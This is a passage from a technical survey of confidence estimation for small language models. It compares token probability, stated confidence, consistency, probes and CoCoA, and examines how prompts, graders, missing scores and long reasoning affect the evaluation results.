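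Sampling also needs some randomness. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable next token, so every sample is the same and the score is useless. Even with randomness, a model can repeat the same mistake. Meyer and colleagues tested two larger models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 99 TriviaQA questions. All three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. The same problem appeared in Mudgal's test of Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model.

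### Trained probes and a combined score

Chuang and colleagues' probe is a four-layer network that reads the activations in the model's eighth-to-last layer. They train it on questions from the training portion of the same question set, with the model's answers marked right or wrong. The confidence is $g(h)$, where $h$ is the activations and $g$ is the trained network.

A probe adds very little computation to a single run, but preparing it takes more work, because a developer has to collect and grade many answers from each new model. Phone users also ask questions that belong to no question set. For each of their 14 sets, Chuang and colleagues therefore train a second probe on only the other 13. This is closer to real use, although TriviaQA-style trivia or questions about a user's own emails may differ from all 14.

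For CoCoA, Vashurin and colleagues multiply the uncertainty of the answer's text by its average dissimilarity to $M$ samples:

$$U_{\mathrm{CoCoA}}=-\ln P(y\mid x)\;\times\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1-s(y,y_i)\bigr),$$

where $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. For the answer with a sequence probability of .36, the first factor is 1.02. If its average dissimilarity to the samples is .3, the result is .31. They also tried adding the two parts, and comparing all the samples with one another instead of only with the chosen answer. Neither worked as well.

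CoCoA multiplies two uncertainties, and the second is zero if every sample repeats the answer. The product is then also zero, however improbable the text was, so a consistently repeated mistake gets the highest possible confidence. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the larger of the two uncertainties instead. Low token probabilities would then still count, but the two uncertainties would first need a common scale, since $-\ln P$ has no upper limit.

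| Method | What it reads | Runs of the small model per question | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | probabilities of the answer's tokens | 1 | nothing |
| p(True) | probabilities of "True" and "False" | 2, the second very short | nothing |
| Stated confidence, one step | text | 1 | nothing |
| Stated confidence, two steps | text | 2, the second short | nothing |
| Consistency | text | usually 5 to 20 | a similarity measure, sometimes a second model |
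| Semantic entropy | text and token probabilities | usually 5 to 20 | an entailment model |
| Probe | internal activations | 1 | graded answers for training |
| CoCoA | text and token probabilities | 11 in Hobelsberger and colleagues' test | a similarity model |

Developers can often see more of a model on a device than of a commercial model behind an interface, because they can read an open model's probabilities and activations. If the software returns only text, they can still use the model's stated confidence or the consistency of its answers. Time and battery are harder limits. Sampling ten extra answers takes the small model about eleven times the work, so sending the question to a larger model might use less time and battery than finding out whether the larger model is needed.

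### The same answer after different prompts

The probability of an answer depends on all the text before it, including the instructions in the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much this dependence affects comparisons between token probability and stated confidence.

Kim and Kang used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B. Each model answered questions in its own words from four question sets, which were TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and a group of four MMLU subjects. This gives 20 combinations of model and question set. The prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the label marking the answer right or wrong fixed.

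Only the token probability changed. A researcher can place any answer after any text and compute the probability the model assigns to it in that context, even if the model would not have written that answer itself. Kim and Kang did this in three contexts, always using the length-normalised probability.

| Context | Text in the user's message | How the model's reply begins |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | the question, followed by "Answer:" | with the answer itself |
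| Answer slot | the question alone | with "Answer:" and then the answer |
| Guess slot | the full instructions and the question | with "Guess:" and then the answer |

The model wrote its answers in the guess slot. In the other two contexts, the score is for an answer the model produced under a different prompt.

| Average over 20 combinations | Stated confidence | Token probability, bare | Token probability, answer slot | Token probability, guess slot |
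|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.549 | 0.757 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.297 | 0.308 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.444 | 0.496 | 0.511 | 0.392 |

Token probability ranks answers better than stated confidence does in the guess slot, but clearly worse in the bare context, where it is only slightly better than chance. Its AUROC was higher in the guess slot than in the bare context for all 20 combinations. Since rescaling the scores would leave AUROC unchanged, the guess slot must have changed the order in which token probability ranks the same answers.

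ECE changed by an average of 0.287 in individual combinations, but increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, leaving averages of 0.309 and 0.308. The average token probability was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the guess slot, so the model looked underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second. Which gave better calibration depended on how hard the questions were. The guess slot did better in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model got more than half the questions right, and in none where it got fewer than half right.

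These changes are about as large as the differences that such comparisons are meant to measure. In the bare context, the two methods differed by an average of 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC. Moving to the guess slot changed the difference by 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC. The better method switched in 8 of the 20 combinations under each metric, counting only cases where the 95% confidence intervals clearly favoured one method in each context. Without that condition, it switched in five more under AUROC.

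Other choices mattered less. Using only the probability of the answer's first token changed the difference in ECE by about 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and other ways of estimating calibration error changed it by at most 0.027.

### Why the instruction matters most

The bare context and the guess slot differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang changed the parts of the prompt separately. They combined four sets of instructions with two words at the start of the reply and measured the AUROC of token probability for each combination.

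| Instructions | Reply starts with "Answer:" | Reply starts with "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| The full instructions without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| The full instructions | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Telling the model to give only a short guess produces the largest improvement in both columns. Asking for a probability as well makes almost no difference when the reply starts with "Guess:" and lowers AUROC slightly when it starts with "Answer:". The exact contribution of each part depends on the order in which you add them.

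A likely reason is that instruction-tuned models tend to answer a plain question in a full sentence. If the question is who was the man behind the Chipmunks, the reply "David Seville" alone is then improbable even if the model can identify him, partly because the form is unexpected. When the instructions ask for a short answer, the probability depends more on uncertainty about the content. The average probabilities fit this explanation. With "Answer:" at the start, adding the instruction alone raised them from .185 to .562.

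This also makes the main result less alarming. When Kim and Kang started from the short-answer instruction instead of the bare question, moving to the guess slot changed the difference in AUROC by only 0.050 on average, and there was no longer a clear switch in which method was better in any combination. A researcher who saves the probabilities while the model writes its answer avoids most of the problem, because the score then comes from the prompt that produced the answer. The risk is greater when someone scores stored answers later with a new, shorter prompt.

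Published descriptions don't always make clear which of these happened. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 studies that compare stated confidence with a score based on probabilities or sampling. For 4 of the 15 methods in them, the context was not stated outright and had to be inferred from how the method works. Kim and Kang chose the studies deliberately, so this doesn't show how common the omission is.

The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, and it also appeared when the models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. It persisted under exact-match grading but was small for most models on multiple-choice questions. In base models, which have no instruction tuning, AUROC rose in only 9 of the 20 combinations. This result would fit the explanation above, but many base models often did not follow the requested format, and only 12% of Ministral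 3 8B's questions remained.

An app's confidence threshold has to be set for a specific prompt. The average probability was .149 in one context and .732 in the other, so a cutoff of .50 would reject most answers in the first and accept most in the second. Kim and Kang also fitted a correction that converts token probabilities into realistic percentages. When they applied a correction from one context to scores from the other, the Brier score got worse in all 20 combinations. A developer who shortens the prompt to save time should therefore set the threshold again.

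Kim and Kang also scored the answer key's text instead of the model's answer, and average AUROC in the guess slot rose from 0.757 to 0.783. This improvement is of no use in practice because the score depends on the right answer, which a phone doesn't have.

### Confidence in one's own answer

Stated confidence also changes with the prompt. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers of their two larger models fixed and asked for confidence in different but equivalent ways, for example as the probability of being wrong. The scores changed by an average of .043 to .084, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of .80.

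p(True) and two-step stated confidence may also depend on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models an MMLU question with one of its four options as the answer. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They repeated this for every option and measured confidence by p(True), as a stated percentage, or in words from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers.

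All six models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The table gives the increase for the three small ones.

| Model | p(True) | Percentage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .134 | .081 | .237 |
| Qwen3 4B | .164 | .195 | .416 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .312 | .121 | .273 |

The effect also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options. It is the opposite of simple flattery, in which a model would express more confidence in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model trusts an answer because the model appears to have chosen it. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other), so the position of the answer may not account for the whole difference.

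They recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had supplied it, which improved calibration. This is attractive on a small device because it needs no training and no more runs than other two-step methods. But their test scored all four options of each question, three of which are always wrong, so average accuracy was 25%. Under those conditions, almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's scores will improve ECE. They report ECE, the Brier score and average confidence, none of which shows by itself whether the change helps identify the model's mistakes.

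Kim and Kang found a related pattern when they did not tell models who had written the answer. When a model got a question wrong, it stated .044 more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer. Stated confidence also barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones. Models stated only .056 more confidence in the reference answer than in another model's wrong answer, and they gave both the same score in 46% of the pairs.

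The wording of a correct answer had a larger effect. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, models' stated confidence was .114 higher for the main form than for the first alternative. When a model checks answers from another source, such as a database or another model, an unfamiliar spelling may therefore affect its confidence more than an error does.

### Answers without a readable score

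Stated confidence can also be missing, a problem that token probability does not have. A small model may not follow the requested format, or may reach the length limit before it gives a number. Chuang and colleagues discard the affected questions for the stated-confidence methods, and Hobelsberger and colleagues also remove replies that their program can't read.

The missing questions are probably not a random sample, so losing them could distort the results. In Kim and Kang's test, the largest loss was about 10% of the questions, for Ministral 3 8B on TruthfulQA. Many of the answers were too long to leave room for the probability, so questions that invite long explanations were more likely to disappear. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report interference with their internal computation, found that unreadable replies generally became more common as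 the interference increased.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It gives no readable confidence for 20 of the 100, and 15 of those 20 answers are wrong. Of the other 80 answers, 55 (69%) are right. If the model states a confidence of .70 for each of these 80, its ECE on them is only about .01, although it is right on just 60% of the full set. The bias could go the other way if the model tended to omit its confidence on easy questions.

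Discarding questions also makes comparisons between methods less fair. On GSM8K, Hobelsberger and colleagues had 500 answers for sequence probability but only 462 or 468 for stated confidence with several samples. Accuracy was 69% for sequence probability and 75% or 78% for stated confidence. Much of that difference probably comes from choosing the most common of five answers, but some may come from the missing questions. Either way, the AUROC values were calculated on different sets of answers.

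Most of a model's confidence scores can be missing. When Kim and Kang asked for confidence from 0 to 100 and kept only replies with the correct label, 26% of Llama 3 8B's replies remained, compared with at least 99% for each of the other four models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore treats readability and calibration as separate problems. It averages stated confidence only over prompt versions with at least 80% valid outputs, and even for those versions, average confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy.

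Researchers can instead give the missing scores a value. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) counts them as a confidence of 0, which affected up to 5.9% of questions. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) compares dropping them with filling in the median of the other scores for the same problem. Using 0 is closer to how a cautious app would treat a missing score, since it would probably abstain or route the question elsewhere. But it ranks correct answers with no score below every wrong answer that has one.

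Kim and Kang remove answers without a stated confidence, then compare stated confidence and token probability on the remaining answers. The comparison is fair for those answers, but it doesn't account for the fact that token probability could still have scored the removed ones.

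## How are free-form answers graded, and how does grading change the ranking of methods?

AUROC and ECE compare confidence scores with a mark of right or wrong for each answer. For free-form answers, a person or a program has to assign that mark, and human grading is expensive. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 relied on an automatic grader, but only 14 of those checked it against human judgement. The most common grader was another language model (26 papers), followed by word overlap (19), exact or approximate matching (14) and similarity of meaning (11), and some papers used more than one. Ilia and Aziz couldn't identify the grader in seven papers.

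### One correct answer, several verdicts

TriviaQA's answer key gives "David Seville" for a question about the man behind the Chipmunks. A model might reply "The man behind the Chipmunks was David Seville", which is correct but wordy.

If the reference answer is "David Seville" and a model replies with a full sentence containing that name, exact match rejects the reply because it requires the two texts to be identical apart from capitals and punctuation. Containment accepts the reply because it only requires one text to contain the other. It would also accept "David" alone, or "David Seville or Walt Disney".

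ROUGE-L measures word overlap. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. If this series has $L$ words, the answer $n$ words and the reference $m$ words, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{L}{n},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{L}{m},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The sentence has eight words and shares two with the reference, so its precision is .25, its recall 1 and its F1 .40. Researchers usually count an answer as right if its F1 reaches some threshold, so this sentence would be right at a threshold of .3 but wrong at .5. Later papers report different thresholds for the original test of semantic entropy. *Position* (2026), a critique of uncertainty methods, gives .3, while *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński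 and colleagues, 2025) gives .5.

Suppose another model answers this question with "David Bowie". One of the two words matches the reference, so this wrong answer gets an F1 of .50, higher than the correct sentence. No F1 threshold can then accept the correct answer and reject the wrong one.

| Grader | "David Seville" | "The man behind the Chipmunks was David Seville" | "David Bowie" |
|---|---|---|---|
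| Exact match | right | wrong | wrong |
| Containment | right | right | wrong |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 1.00 | .40 | .50 |
| ROUGE-L, recall only | 1.00 | 1.00 | .50 |
| BLEU, common implementation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recall ignores extra words, so the sentence scores well, but a model could also score well by listing several names. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) explains the zeros for BLEU, a measure built for translation. BLEU compares runs of up to four words, and widely used code returns zero when either text is shorter than four words. Most reference answers in common question sets have one or two words, so even a perfect answer scores zero.

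Embedding graders use a model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how similar the lists are. They can match paraphrases that have no words in common, but they also need a similarity threshold for marking an answer correct. Santilli and colleagues tested thresholds of .4 and .9 for one such grader, SentenceBERT. The Chipmunks sentence contains more than the bare name, so it could easily pass at .4 and fail at .9.

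A model judge is a language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, and outputs yes or no for whether the two answers mean the same thing. It should accept a correct answer written as a full sentence, and it needs no threshold. Like the other graders, it depends on the answer key being right.

### What a stricter grader does to a comparison

Kim and Kang graded the same answers from five small models by containment and by exact match. On TriviaQA, SciQ and MMLU, exact match lowered average accuracy from .493 to .387, although they had told the models to keep their answers short. On TruthfulQA, whose reference answers are mostly full sentences, accuracy under exact match was .023 to .048, or about 17 to 39 right answers per model. That is too few for a useful AUROC, so they left TruthfulQA out of this test.

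The stricter grader also changed which confidence score looked better calibrated. When Kim and Kang measured token probability after the bare question, it was mostly too low, while stated confidence was always too high. The stricter grader lowered accuracy, bringing it closer to token probability and further from stated confidence. The difference in ECE between the two methods shifted in favor of token probability in all 15 combinations of model and question set, by .181 on average. When they instead measured token probability with the prompt that had produced the answers, both scores were too high, and the difference shifted by only .005.

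An underconfident method can look well calibrated because the grader rejects too many right answers. AUROC was less sensitive here. The difference in AUROC between the two methods changed by .033 on average in the first case and .027 in the second. But these answers were short, and both graders only compared strings. Longer answers and a wider choice of graders have a larger effect on AUROC.

### Random errors and errors with a shared cause

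Suppose a confidence score has a true AUROC of $A$, and the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with confidence. Let $a$ be the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong, and $r$ the share of rejected answers that are actually right. AUROC compares one accepted answer with one rejected answer, and there are three cases:

- With probability $(1-a)(1-r)$ both marks are correct, and the accepted answer has the higher confidence with probability $A$.
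- With probability $ar$ both marks are mistaken, and this probability is $1-A$.
- Otherwise both answers are really right or both are really wrong, and the probability is one half.

Santilli and colleagues add up these cases. The sum simplifies to

$$A_{\text{measured}}=\tfrac12+(1-a-r)\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

Every method moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the expected order of the methods stays the same as long as $a+r$ is below 1. If both shares equal $p$, this becomes the formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues give for a grader that flips each mark with probability $p$:

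$$A_{\text{measured}}=A(1-2p)+p.$$

If 10% of the marks are flipped, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. The better method's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so researchers need more questions to detect it.

The shorter formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which is rare in practice. If a model gets 80% of the questions right and the grader flips 10% of the marks at random, 8 of every 26 answers marked wrong are right. An AUROC of 0.80 then falls to about 0.70, not the 0.74 that the shorter formula gives. Random grading errors lower AUROC more when the model is very accurate, because a few right answers marked wrong make up a large part of the "wrong" group.

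Grading errors that share a cause with the confidence score are worse because they can change how methods rank. For example, suppose a model gives four right and four wrong answers, with two short and two long ones in each group. One confidence score is high for every right answer and low for every wrong one. Another depends only on length and is high for every short answer. The grader then mistakenly marks two of the right answers wrong.

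| Confidence score | AUROC with correct marks | Two right answers rejected at random (average) | The two long right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High for right answers | 1.00 | .83 | .83 |
| High for short answers | .50 | .50 | .83 |

If the grader's mistakes are random, the length score is still at chance. But if the grader rejects the long answers, the length score ties with the perfect score. In general, a method looks better than it is if the grader tends to accept high-confidence wrong answers or reject low-confidence right ones. It looks worse than it is if the grader tends to accept wrong answers with low confidence or reject right answers with high confidence.

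### Answer length as the shared cause

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens with real graders. They used seven graders, eight uncertainty methods, and four models with about 7 billion parameters each: Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral. The factual questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so the models' answers were usually longer than the reference answers.

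Sequence probability favors short answers, and so does the F1 version of ROUGE-L, which falls with every added word that isn't in the reference. Santilli and colleagues tested answer length alone as an uncertainty measure. It was competitive under the word-overlap and embedding graders but came last under the model judges. The ranking of sequence probability, perplexity and probes also varied greatly with the grader.

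Four annotators judged each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B to test which graders were reliable. The graders that agreed best with the annotators were Qwen2.5 72B with a yes/no prompt and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. ROUGE-L recall, with every word of the reference required, came next. These three graders also ranked the uncertainty methods more consistently than the others did. Some of the other graders showed no agreement with the annotators because a badly chosen threshold gave nearly every answer the same mark.

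The annotators had to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so the test measures how well a grader applies the answer key, which is what matters for choosing between graders. Asking for full sentences probably made the length problem larger than it would be with short answers like Kim and Kang's.

Factors other than length can also affect both the uncertainty score and the grade, and they are harder to detect. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could do this, since they lower both the model's token probabilities and the answer's overlap with the reference. A trained probe is linked to the grader more directly because it learns from the grader's marks. If the grader rejects long answers, the probe can learn to give them low confidence, which will raise its score on a test that uses the same grader. A small set of human-labelled test answers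 would reveal the problem.

### Choosing a convenient grader

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by picking the grader that most favors a particular method. They counted how often each of 14 methods finished in the top three on CoQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD 2.0, first using the average result over several model judges as a reference, and then using the grader and settings most favorable to each method.

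| Method | In the top three, average of several judges | In the top three, most favorable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| p(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |

Choosing the most favorable grader from a long list moves perplexity from rarely ranking in the top three to ranking there in almost half the tests, even though its uncertainty scores stay the same. This is a worst case, because the best result from so many graders will always look flattering. But a researcher who tries a few graders while developing a method, and keeps the one that seems to work, gets a milder form of the same advantage without cheating.

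Answer length ranked in the top three in 31.2% of the tests even with model judges, but it ranked last with the judges in Santilli and colleagues' comparison. The two teams used different models and ways of generating answers, and in some settings long answers probably are wrong more often, for example because a model produces rambling text when it lacks the relevant information. A method that depends on length therefore isn't necessarily flawed, but its score becomes misleading when the grader also depends on length.

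Ilia and Aziz checked rankings directly against human marks. They used four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B) and seven uncertainty methods. They took 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. They sorted the graders by F1, which here measures how well a grader identifies the answers the human annotator accepted.

The largest reversal came on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 7B. When humans graded the answers, the best method was a form of consistency that counts how many sampled answers do not contradict the model's answer (AUROC 0.82). The worst was predictive entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities of the sampled answers are (0.67). With graders whose F1 was above 0.7, the consistency method had an average rank of 1.5 and predictive entropy 6. With graders whose F1 was below 0.3, their average ranks were 6.3 and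 1.3.

Across the models and question sets, the best methods usually lost the most AUROC. Some of this is expected because even random errors pull high values towards 0.5 more than low ones. Picking the best of seven methods on only 100 questions also favors a method that was partly lucky with the human marks. But neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a near-complete reversal of the ranking.

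A high F1 doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Even graders with an F1 of about .8 to .9 differed noticeably in how well they reproduced the human ranking of methods. Two graders can make the same number of mistakes, one mostly on high-confidence answers and the other mostly on low-confidence ones. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend labelling some answers by hand and checking whether the grader ranks the methods in the same order as the human labels. In their tests, a fairly small number of labels was enough to tell good graders from bad ones.

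### Model judges and their limits

Model judges are the best automatic option for short factual answers. They agreed most closely with people in Santilli and colleagues' test, they were the least affected by length, and they don't require a threshold. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that all the judging for their experiments cost about $40.

A judge's verdict can still change between runs, or when the prompt or the model changes. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the AUROC of an uncertainty method could have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or roughly 0.08 either way at 95% confidence. Many published differences between methods are smaller than this. They recommend calculating AUROC separately for each of several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduces it little further.

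The halving is less informative than it sounds, because the judges were drawn at random, with replacement, from a pool of 14 judge calls, and averaging four independent draws always halves the standard deviation. It doesn't measure mistakes that all the judges make. If every judge tends to accept fluent but wrong answers, the average will have the same bias. Using judges from different model families is a better safeguard than calling one model repeatedly, but errors that all the judges miss can only be found by comparing their grades with human labels.

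A judge related to the model under test may make the same errors, and so accept wrong answers that the model gives confidently. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model both as the judge and within the uncertainty method could inflate that method's results, though they expect the effect to be limited because judges make few mistakes. In their own experiments, Qwen2.5 72B judged answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. Its judgments agreed well with human labels of the 7B model's answers, which suggests that the judge made few errors but doesn't show whether those errors fell on confident answers.

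Ilia and Aziz's results suggest that this can happen. Llama 3.1 8B graded its own TriviaQA answers and was among the three best graders on that dataset. But the wrong answers it accepted tended to have high length-normalised probability, which unfairly favours that uncertainty method. This is weak evidence, because there were only 100 answers and few such mistakes. It is still a good reason not to let a small model grade itself, even when its overall agreement with people is high.

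People also sometimes disagree about whether an answer is correct. Two annotators who graded the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement of .88 on TriviaQA and .75 on the ambiguous AmbigQA questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. No grader can be expected to agree with human judgments more closely than people do.

### Finding the number in a mathematics answer

Mathematical answers are easy to compare, because two numbers are either equal or not, but a program first has to extract the answer from the model's solution. A solution to a GSM8K problem contains many numbers. The program may look for a phrase such as "the answer is", or take the last number in the text, and then remove commas and currency signs. For the problem about Natalia's clips, a program that takes the last number correctly extracts 72 from "48 + 24 = 72", but it extracts 2 from "She sold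 72 clips in 2 months" and marks a right answer wrong.

Small models are more likely than larger ones to break the expected answer format. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) compared automatic graders with human marks on 100 GSM8K questions for each of two small models.

| Grader | SmolLM2 1.7B, marked right | Llama 3.1 8B, marked right |
|---|---|---|
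| Human | 43 | 81 |
| Their own extraction program | 37 | 84 |
| lm-evaluation-harness, a standard testing tool | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 49 | 83 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 42 | 81 |

The extraction program rejected at least six right answers from SmolLM2 and accepted at least three wrong ones from Llama. The standard tool's figures are much too low, but part of the gap may come from different answers, because the tool normally uses its own prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's grades matched the human grades on 99 of the 100 answers from SmolLM2 and on all 100 from Llama. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo's grades matched on only 94 of SmolLM2's, so describing a grader as "a model judge" isn't specific enough.

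Extraction errors are unlikely to be random. A solution that ends in an unusual way may have both a low token probability and a final number that the program can't find. The grader then marks a correct, low-confidence answer as wrong, which makes token probability look like a better measure of uncertainty than it is.

### Which tokens should count

A probability-based score can cover the whole solution or only the final number. If it covers the whole solution and is normalised by length, it can barely change even when the model seriously doubts the final number. For example, suppose a solution has 100 tokens of working, each with a probability of .95, followed by a one-token answer. If the probability of the answer falls from .99 to .30, the score falls only from .950 to .939.

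Scoring only the number, by contrast, mostly measures whether the model can finish its own calculation, and reveals little about whether that calculation was the right one. The model is almost certain to write 72 after "48 + 24 =", but it is also almost certain to write 144 if it misread the problem and wrote "48 + 96 =".

The probability of the whole solution can still work well, as it did in Hobelsberger and colleagues' test on GSM8K. A doubtful step anywhere lowers this probability, and so does the extra length that harder problems tend to need. Length is less of a concern here than with trivia, because a grader that compares numbers doesn't penalise extra words. It still matters when a solution reaches the length limit before giving an answer.

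The simplest way to measure consistency is to compare only the final numbers. "She sold 48 + 24 = 72 clips" and "She sold 48 + 96 = 144 clips" have a Jaccard similarity of .60, because they share six of their ten distinct words and symbols. A method that compares full solutions would treat them as largely in agreement. Papers should therefore report which part of the text each method used. Kim and Kang, for example, calculate token probability only on the extracted answer, but their models did not show any working.

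Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 uncertainty methods with and without written reasoning, on question sets that included TriviaQA and GSM8K. Their performance depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned first, so a result for direct answers may not hold when the same model writes out its reasoning.

### Confidence after long reasoning

Many recent small models can produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. This makes the choice of tokens harder and also raises the question of when to measure confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish two quantities. Before reasoning, confidence should be the probability that the model will solve the question $x$. Afterwards, it should be the probability that this particular answer $\hat y$, reached through the reasoning $z$, is correct:

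$$p_{\text{before}}=P(\text{correct}\mid x),\qquad p_{\text{after}}=P(\text{correct}\mid x,z,\hat y).$$

If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, its ideal confidence before reasoning is 0.60 on every attempt. After reasoning, its confidence should be high for the six right answers and low for the other four. A test that marks individual answers will therefore usually favor confidence measured after reasoning. A phone could use the earlier score to send a question to a larger model before the small one spends time and battery on reasoning.

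Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion- and a 30-billion-parameter model to state two numbers. They rewarded the first number for matching the share of correct attempts and the second number for matching the mark on the individual answer. For the 7-billion model, expected calibration error (ECE) on a set of mathematics problems was 52.5% lower than with the best method trained to give only one number. The benefit requires extra training, so a developer can't get it by adding a second question to an existing model's prompt.

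Without such training, confidence estimates after long reasoning are still weak. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten methods on six reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, two of them below 10 billion. The questions covered medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general knowledge. Most of the methods were classifiers trained on other question sets, using the model's internal activations or the text of its reasoning. The best average AUROC was 0.672 and the best ECE was 0.148, but they came from different methods. More complex classifiers did not reliably beat simpler ones.

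Khanmohammadi and colleagues argue that methods based on token probabilities are impractical for such long texts, because storing the full list of possible next tokens at every step takes too much space. The full lists do take too much space, but storing only the probability of each chosen token takes very little. Interpreting those probabilities is harder, because a reasoning model may try an approach, reject it and start again, and an improbable token in an abandoned attempt is weak evidence about the final answer.

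They also removed outputs that were empty or stuck in repetition, which affected the smallest model most. Of 51,951 test questions, 44,409 answers remained for the 3.85-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning (a loss of about 15%) and 50,792 for the 32.8-billion-parameter QwQ-32B (about 2%). A user would count the removed outputs as failures, and a program could easily detect many of them. Removing them makes the small model look more accurate than it is, and the confidence methods aren't credited for detecting its most obvious failures.

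Sampling several answers improves uncertainty estimates but takes a lot of compute. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence, the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, and the plain average of the two. Only one of the three reasoning models it tests, DeepSeek-R1-8B, has fewer than 10 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC on GSM8K, averaged over the three models.

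| Samples per question | Stated confidence | Consistency | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.687 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.633 | 0.777 |
| 5 | 0.759 | 0.682 | 0.808 |
| 8 | 0.775 | 0.707 | 0.824 |

The combined score with two samples does as well as stated confidence alone with eight. Consistency is weak with two samples partly because the answers can only agree or disagree, so most pairs of questions have the same consistency score. Stated confidence helps to break these ties.

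Long reasoning also seems to make consistency less informative. When Del and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the same total number of tokens for long or short reasoning, consistency was a clearly weaker signal with long reasoning. They suggest that a reasoning model already considers and rejects alternatives within a single sample, so a second sample adds less. Each sample could run to 60,000 tokens, so even two would be a heavy load for a phone.

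## What changes when the model picks from given answers?

Giving the model a list of answers removes most of the grading problems of free-form questions. It also makes the confidence score simpler, because the whole answer is one token. But the model can now be right by luck, and its confidence depends on which wrong answers are listed and in what order the answers appear.

### Confidence in one letter

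The prompt gives the question and the lettered options, and usually ends with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the option letter with the highest probability is its answer. Chuang and colleagues use that probability directly as confidence. Other researchers first divide it by the total for all the listed letters. With $K$ options and letters $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$, this normalised confidence is

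$$c=\max_k \frac{P(\ell_k\mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(\ell_j\mid x)}.$$

Suppose A has a probability of .05, B .60, C .10 and D .05, with the other .20 going to tokens such as "The". The raw confidence in B is .60, and the normalised confidence is .60/.80 = .75. The raw score partly reflects how likely the model was to reply with a letter. Normalising removes that part, but the top option's score then can't fall below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of options, or .25 with four.

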